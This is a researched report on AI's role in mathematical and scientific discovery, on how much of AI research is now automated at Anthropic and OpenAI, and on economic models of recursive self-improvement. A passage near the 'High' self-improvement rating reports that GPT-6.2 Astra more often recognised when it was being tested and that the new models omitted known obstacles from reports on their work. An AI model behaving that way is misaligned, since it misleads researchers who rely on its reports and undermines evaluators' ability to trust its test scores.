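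Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Each is a point on the plane, and two points are one unit apart when the difference between their numbers lies on the circle of radius one around zero. A good construction therefore needs a number system with many elements on that circle. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with a sequence of ever larger number systems that have far more such elements, and it used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist.

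OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a simpler version with their comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, reports that the model generated the mathematics in one go and that people later improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The model's argument was valid but more complicated than necessary. Sawin saw that one prime number was enough where the model had used many.

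Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on Erdős's problems, explained that people had missed the answer because finding it required spending a long time on the problem, trying to disprove something Erdős believed, expecting a generalisation of his grid to work, and knowing the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, wrote that it had never occurred to him to look for a counterexample. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation if a person had written it. But he was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, since he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

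The model therefore did the second step well, but people did the first, since OpenAI's staff had given it a collection of Erdős problems. People also put the result to use. Quanta Magazine reports that related techniques led to solutions of other important problems within days.

### How often do the models succeed?

Companies tend to announce their successes but not their failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, from a model called Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried and failed to solve other major problems, but it did not disclose how many. In October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president wrongly said that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that the model had only found published solutions he had not known about.

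Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, set up a fairer test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe how Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each important enough that a person's solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help, no internet access, and limits of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the Lean kernel checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model.

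GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. The test may understate their ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. These translations can be very long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the unit distance proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relies on.

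Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, often with more money, which brought the total to five. One of the extra three was a 1931 question that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction you choose, if *n* is large enough.

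The repeated attempts are relevant to the worry that copies of one model share the same blind spots. On the five problems that Astra solved, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded, including all ten attempts on two of them. All 172 attempts on another 56 problems failed. Success depended far more on the problem than on luck, so running many more copies might not have helped much. But the copies did not always use the same reasoning, as Adamczewski and Bloom believe that the six solutions to one problem contain three distinct arguments.

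These numbers soon went out of date. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from this release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs that anyone can run. The rest need human readers, and OpenAI has warned that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Even if every proof were correct, specialists would need a long time to work out which ones are worth reading, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct.

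### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, is probably the most famous problem in mathematics. It concerns the points where the zeta function, a formula that takes complex numbers as input, equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find, and Riemann proposed that all the others lie on a single vertical line. If he was right, mathematicians can put tight limits on how far the primes deviate from their average spacing.

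On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that this is more Lean code than people have ever written.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they ran it through several independent checking programs in case one had a bug. They also had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis itself and not an easier statement that resembled it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools confirmed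 that his statement matched the one in the library. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own checks, which found no extra assumptions in the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

This is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but Alpöge admits that he does not yet follow all of it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general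 acceptance among mathematicians.

We know less about how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. He says they worked together for about six weeks and he steered the search towards promising approaches, but near the end "Claude far outpaced me". He works for Anthropic and gave this account in the week the company floated on the stock market, but it is still plausible because he takes less credit than he could have.

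Alessandro Maria Masullo may have a second proof. He showed other mathematicians a 900-page draft, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking it. If the draft is correct, the best-known mathematical result by an AI system will also be a case of simultaneous discovery, like the 148 that Ogburn and Thomas listed in 1922.

### A disputed enzyme

Credit is harder to assign in biology. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The same month, the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* gave the account of a research group in Copenhagen, which says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

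Both accounts could be true, since "helped" can describe a small contribution or a large one. If the Copenhagen group is right, people had chosen the problem and collected important evidence before Claude contributed anything, and it is unclear how much Claude added. Other laboratories can test whether the enzymes behave as Anthropic describes, but to learn who had the idea, outsiders would need to compare what the group gave Claude with what Claude produced.

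### Why mathematics and code came first

Volunteers checked 17 million lines of proof in a day. By contrast, developing a new material takes 15 to 20 years on average, according to Tonio Buonassisi, an engineer quoted in MIT Technology Review's *AI is reinventing the way we invent* (2019). There may be 10⁶⁰ molecules that could work as drugs, and a model can keep proposing candidates, but somebody has to make and test them. In mathematics, a computer program can do the testing, and anyone can run more copies of it. Automated laboratories may narrow this difference in speed but not remove it.

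Automatic checking also makes it easier to train better models. Dong-A Ilbo reports that Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof, an earlier mathematical system, on about 80 million statements in Lean. AlphaProof worked through them by trial and error, and Lean confirmed every success without human help.

Code has the same advantage wherever programmers have written good tests. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project in which AI translated the 500,000 lines of the software tool Bun from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A program can check such a translation by comparing what it does with what the old version does. Tests are weaker than proofs, however, because they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

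Even in mathematics, software such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether the theorem is interesting. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, has written that finding the right statement is often much harder for him than proving it. Gowers expects AI systems to become good at posing questions and building theories soon. If he is right, people will lose their clearest remaining advantage. None of the results from 2026 tests his prediction directly, because people posed the question in every case whose origin we know.

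The table shows who did each step. AM, the oldest program in it, is the only one that chose its own problems.

| Case | Choosing the problem | Proposing candidates | Testing | Judging what matters | Putting to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM (1976) | Program, by Lenat's rules | Program | Program, on examples | Program and Lenat | Nobody |
| EURISKO's fleet (1981) | Lenat | Program and Lenat | Program, in simulated battles | Program and Lenat | Lenat |
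| ST5 antenna (2006) | NASA engineers | Program | Simulator, then engineers | Engineers | NASA |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Google staff and mathematicians | Language model | Automatic evaluator | People | Google engineers and mathematicians |
| Unit distance (2026) | Erdős and OpenAI staff | OpenAI's model | Outside mathematicians, later Lean | Mathematicians | Mathematicians |
| FrontierMath Erdős, fixed budget (2026) | Bloom | GPT-6 Astra | Lean | Mathematicians, in progress | Nobody yet |
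| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (2026) | People, for the Erdős problems | OpenAI's model | Lean, for many of them | Mathematicians, mostly still to do | Mostly nobody yet |
| Riemann hypothesis (2026) | Riemann and Alpöge | Claude and Alpöge | Lean and independent checkers | Mathematicians, in progress | Nobody yet |
| Enzyme system (2026) | Copenhagen group, by its account | Disputed | Disputed | People | Unclear |

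## How much of the work of inventing new AI does AI now do?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic. At OpenAI, they complete without help nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. People at both companies still set the research priorities and supply most of the main ideas. The claim that machines will improve their own inventors is about this work of designing, training, testing and running new models, called AI research and development (AI R&D).

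Much of AI R&D is programming, so it has some of the automatic checks that made mathematics and code easy for AI systems. But researchers must also decide which experiments to run with limited compute, and no program can score those decisions in advance. Most available figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the systems they are measuring. Outsiders have tested only small parts of the work.

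### What the agents spend their time on

Epoch AI divides AI R&D into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) used this scheme to sort everything the company's coding agents had written for its research staff. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a "minimal fraction" of the total.

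This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI counted tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A program can take many thousands of tokens and the decision to write it only a sentence, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents made many of the important decisions. It is more informative that OpenAI directly states that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

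### Anthropic's two measures

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has been added to the shared version of a program, so this figure leaves out drafts that engineers threw away.

The share of code that AI writes does not measure how much work people have stopped doing. Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines a day, and Claude starts adding 400 more. Claude now writes 80% of the code, but the engineer writes as much as before. Claude's share would also be 80% if total output stayed at 100 lines a day and the engineer wrote only 20 of them. A line of routine test code also counts as much toward the share as a line that contains a new training method.

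Anthropic's other measure is meant to measure how much responsibility Claude has for the work. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic labels AL4, Claude still works under human supervision. A person may have chosen the project and may still be able to stop it.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A model may wrongly rate a project as led by another model, particularly if it relies on that model's account of what happened. A constant bias would not explain the rise, but a change in how staff record their work could explain part of it. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the records.

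### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI published an update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finish a task on their own, grouping tasks by how long a person would need.

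| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so they do not mean that agents do 46% of OpenAI's short research tasks. Researchers presumably keep many tasks for themselves because they expect an agent to fail.

In October, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person most of a working day. OpenAI's definition of an "intern" says that the system *can* do tasks lasting several days, which is compatible with failing at most of them. Human help also makes a large difference. According to the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed over the previous six months.

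Success varies even more by type of work. Three of the rates below come from the November report. The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure cover August to October and come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories are much broader than others, so they may overlap.

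| Type of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference means running a finished model, and serving means delivering its answers to users. Code for these jobs has to work quickly and reliably across large numbers of chips, and a small mistake can affect everything that depends on the code. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to read measurements and report anything unusual. The difference between 79% and 25% suggests that agents are better at monitoring the infrastructure of AI research than at building it.

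### How delegation can distort the success rates

OpenAI warns that its success rates depend partly on what researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks involving inference code. If one task in five is monitoring and the rest involve inference code, the overall success rate is 36%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more monitoring, so that it makes up three tasks in five, the overall rate rises to 57% even though the agents have not improved.

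Something like this may have happened. The September report highlighted the growth of two categories, technical help and monitoring, which also had the two highest success rates in November. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of the problem, because a three-hour task can be easy or hard for an agent.

The success rate can also understate how much the agents have improved, because OpenAI's researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, and agents fail more often at harder tasks. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect is larger. To find out, OpenAI could give successive models the same set of past research tasks and have a person or an automatic test check whether each attempt worked.

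The scoring method adds further uncertainty. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the sessions and used only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, because flawed work can look finished, excluding the unclear cases would make the agents look better than they are.

The doubling for shorter tasks and the larger proportional rise for longer ones probably reflect some real improvement, because the models also improved on other tests during those months. But we cannot say that the agents became twice as capable.

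### More activity is not the same as faster progress

OpenAI's staff use agents far more than they did at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. By October, researchers were each running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). At busy times, more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once.

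eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents and not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails uses a full agent-workday, just like one that solves the problem. Five agents may also repeat each other's work, or spend a day on something that a good engineer would have finished before lunch.

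Spending figures have the same weakness. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used about $600 of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth of users reached at least $23,000 a day. These sums show that researchers find agents useful enough to keep running, though the researchers don't pay for them themselves.

The volume of text has grown even faster. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours Everyday Than Human Researchers* reports that the typical research employee's output has risen 124-fold since December, and that each active contributor ships several times as much code. These figures measure output, and no one claims that OpenAI's research has sped up 124-fold.

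How much AI speeds up one kind of work is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the whole project. Suppose a researcher spends four days writing code, four days waiting for an experiment to run, and two days deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If an agent writes the same code in half a day, coding is eight times faster, but the project still takes six and a half days instead of ten, so it is only about one and a half times as fast. Even if the agent produced the code instantly, the project would take six days.

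OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort, and it names compute as another bottleneck. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025. But its compute also grew a great deal over that period, so the increase might have happened without better agents. A researcher can also learn less from many poorly chosen experiments than from one good one.

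Some of the less impressive numbers may be better evidence that agents help. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in a main channel for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel that took over those requests. Agents seem to have replaced work that people needed to do, although technical help is only one part of research.

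OpenAI also asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. According to iXBT, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. Those are large sacrifices, but they were hypothetical, and people can badly misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

The best measure would be how fast the resulting models improve. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own version has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. TechRadar notes that the two versions use different tests, so the difference between the two rates does not show that OpenAI has sped up. Whether AI's help speeds up progress is a separate question from how much of the work it does.

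### Who had the main ideas?

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers about the origin of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. Infobae gives the answers team by team.

Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers responsible for it said people came up with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra. Models had helped the researchers implement those ideas.

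Their answers were different for GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the coding tool Codex. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was their own, but it only started working well after Codex suggested a change.

For both models, the researchers who worked on post-training (the later, reward-based stage) and those who worked on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

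So AI, working with people, contributed to some of the central ideas in one part of one model. Codex had begun to help with the step of proposing candidates, as well as with building and testing them. No researcher described it as choosing the problem.

The evidence consists of a few people's recollections, and credit is hard to divide when an idea comes out of a conversation between a researcher and a model. A researcher who asks a good question may feel that the answer was partly theirs, or a model may offer ten suggestions and a person may pick out the one worth trying. Lenat had the same difficulty when he gave himself 60% of the credit for EURISKO's winning fleet. Researchers may understate an AI system's part because they want credit, while a company that sells AI may welcome reports that it contributed.

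OpenAI's staff generally think they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that people have to check closely before using it on a large scale. One pre-training researcher thought they were still better than agents at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last. The change in the pre-training team's answers gives some support to that doubt, since GPT-6.2 Astra arrived less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

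### OpenAI's "High" rating for self-improvement

OpenAI rates its models for dangerous abilities, including AI self-improvement, under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI warned that self-improving AI could bring a "major acceleration in the rate of AI R&D" (reported in Buntz, 2025, *OpenAI framework*).

That version has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI R&D. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other would be OpenAI keeping up, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

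The High threshold is therefore a standard for assistance. A model good enough at engineering could meet it without having an original idea. The gap between the two thresholds is very large, because human researchers with excellent assistants are still doing the research themselves.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the safety document published with it, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model launched at the same time, falls below that threshold.

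The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the five tests that OpenAI used:

- **Internal Research Debugging** gives the model the code and logs from failed experiments at OpenAI and asks what went wrong.
- **KernelGen 1P** asks it to write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output.
- **NanoGPT** asks it to reduce the time needed to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy.
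- **PostTrainBench Lite** asks it to improve an already trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute.
- **MLE-Bench Revised** asks it to train a model on data from a competition, then ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions.

Somebody has already chosen the problem in all five tests. Four of them also give the model a score it can try to improve, as AlphaEvolve's evaluators do. All five are good tests of engineering, which is most of what the High threshold is about, but they don't show whether a model can find a research question worth asking.

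Mowshowitz was struck by a huge jump on NanoGPT. He thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture but good enough when OpenAI combines them with its experience of using the model. OpenAI has some evidence of that kind from an internal poll, reported by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The comparison closely follows the wording of the High threshold. The result is strong, but the group is very small and everyone in it works for the company that made the model.

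The system card also describes behaviour that makes such a model harder to use for research. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so its scores may be a poorer guide to how it behaves in ordinary work. Both new models were also more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work, so a researcher who relies on such a report may base the next experiment on a wrong result.

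### What outsiders have found

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days, did all the engineering themselves and wrote up their results. The people who wrote the original papers judged the agents' papers and rejected both. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results.

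The outcome matches what OpenAI's researchers say about their agents, that they are good at carrying out experiments but worse at deciding which experiments would settle a question. But two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to the problem, and human researchers write many papers that reviewers reject. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since July.

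The best-known independent experiment on AI and programming speed is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

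The slowdown is a poor guide to the present because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026, and because these programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. The more lasting finding is that skilled people misjudged AI's effect on their own work by almost 40 percentage points, which is a reason to treat surveys of satisfied researchers with caution.

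METR began a larger experiment later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many participants also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This likely excluded the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger. OpenAI has a similar problem, because there too the people who choose the tasks influence the result. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

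Checking AI's work can take up some of the time that AI saves. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Programmers added several times as many lines of code in the first month after adoption, but the increase disappeared within about two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by around 30% and the code became about 40% more complex, and these effects lasted. The paper traced much of the later slowdown to the build-up of flawed and complicated code, and concluded that quality control had become a major bottleneck.

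These projects used the tools of 2024 and 2025. Newer agents can do some of the checking themselves, but the problem remains. TechRadar's account of the November report mentions work that seemed finished but needed substantial correction. If agents produce work faster than people can review it, researchers must either leave some of it waiting or trust it without checking it.

RAND, an American policy research institute, reviewed the public evidence in October 2026. Its report, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore et al., 2026), found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The report also found it unclear how much AI is speeding up the research.

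Companies use models internally before they release or describe them, so their disclosures can lag behind what AI already does. Sarma and colleagues note that neither AI companies nor the leading chip makers systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each improvement comes from ideas that AI produced. OpenAI's interviews about GPT-6.2 Astra, published a month later, give a first, partial account of where the ideas came from.

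Research agents also create a security problem long before they can run a laboratory. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of an agent could subtly influence the models it helps build, even if people chose all of its projects.

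## Could AI that improves AI run away from its makers?

AI could in principle speed up its own improvement until people could not keep up. By late 2026 nobody had shown that this was happening, and a rough estimate by a group of economists suggested that AI's help with AI research was still too weak to cause it. Researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Whether the loop runs away depends on which of two effects is stronger. Better AI makes the next improvement easier to find, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder.

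Speed and control are separate questions, because a company could still be able to stop its own research program that gets faster every month.

### The missing step in Good's argument

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design one that is better still. Good concluded that this would lead to an intelligence explosion, but his premises do not guarantee it. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some test designs one that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 200. Progress could also slow because each design takes longer than the last.

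To get an explosion, Good also needed to assume that machines get better at making improvements faster than improvements get harder to make. His famous passage neither states nor defends this assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection, noting that there may be no explosion if ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop hits a bottleneck.

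In most industries that economists have studied, the missing premise is false. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, provides the best-known evidence. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The paper also reports falling research productivity in farming and medicine.

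Chip design has a similar feedback loop, since engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous ones. Those computers have improved enormously, yet research productivity still fell. AI may be different because a better AI system could do the designers' work, whereas a faster chip only gives them a better tool. If AI did all of that work, every improvement in AI would also add to the research workforce.

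### A model of the race

Economists usually describe this with a model that Jones published in 1995:

**growth rate of *A* = θ · *A*^(−β) · *R*^λ**

Here *A* is the level of AI software, meaning everything that determines how much a given set of chips can do, such as training methods and code. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. *R* is research effort, and θ is a constant.

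Whether progress runs away depends on the other two quantities, β and λ. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. A research staff of constant size makes slower and slower progress whenever β is above zero, which is what Bloom and his colleagues observed.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed set of chips. Doubling *A* then doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, continues at the same rate if it equals 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

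The table gives three made-up cases with λ = 1, in which the first doubling of the software takes a year.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 192 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 5 years | 31 years |

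Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before when β is 0.5, and twice as long when β is 2. AI still helps a great deal when β is 2, because with a constant number of human researchers each doubling would take four times as long as the last. AI can therefore do all the research, and do it well, without causing an explosion.

If the doublings in the fast case continued forever, the software would become infinitely good after about 41 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers who use such models expect real progress to follow the curve for a while and then fall below it, but they disagree about how far it would get first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient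 after AI takes over the research. That assumed range equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of AI.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can estimate λ/β from past growth rates. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if both tripled each year, the ratio is 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration. The highest was for language models, with a 90% range from about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by reward) extended well below 1.

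Counting papers on language models is a poor way to measure the research effort behind them, because some of that work was done in other fields. Residual connections, a technique language models rely on, came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025 instead. They assumed that software efficiency tripled each year, while the company's compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute given two-thirds of the weight, the ratio of efficiency growth to growth in research inputs is just under 1.

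Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, worked out what the higher estimates would mean. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged the results for the three fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assumed full automation with no shortage of compute or data. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, software would be improving ten times as fast after about 17 months, so improvements that now take a year would take about five weeks.

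The value of λ is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make well over twice as much progress, whereas λ is normally 1 or below in Jones's model because researchers duplicate each other's work. If we set λ to 1 and lower β to keep their ratio the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which is harder to estimate.

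Software is also only part of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year better hardware multiplies the available compute by about 1.5 and higher spending multiplies it by 2.5, while better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying it by a further 3. By those figures, software accounts for less than half of the growth, so making software improve ten times as fast would speed up overall growth about fivefold, which would still be an extraordinary change.

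Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the ratio could be wrong. All the estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. The estimates also mostly leave out post-training and improvements to the tools around a model, so the true ratio could be higher. Finally, the economic model has only been used to describe economies that grow by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

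### More researchers or better ones?

The usual calculation also treats improving AI as equivalent to adding researchers. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion", because in this calculation AI systems become cheaper to run without becoming more intelligent.

He considers it a kind of lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But nobody knows how much research a given gain in intelligence would add. Such a gain might be worth far more than extra copies if some problems need one very able researcher rather than a thousand mediocre ones, but it might also take much longer to achieve.

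*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) tries to include both effects. In its model, better technology increases the research each chip can do and reduces the share of tasks that only people can perform. These two kinds of progress help in different ways, since extra copies of a model don't help with a task the model cannot do. The paper leaves out limits on compute for training and experiments, so it describes when AI could replace researchers' thinking, but not when the need to run experiments would slow research.

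### How long each round takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system can help build its successor only after it is finished. Ord calls the time it takes to get from one system to the next the "generation time". He proves that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero, however large the improvement in each generation.

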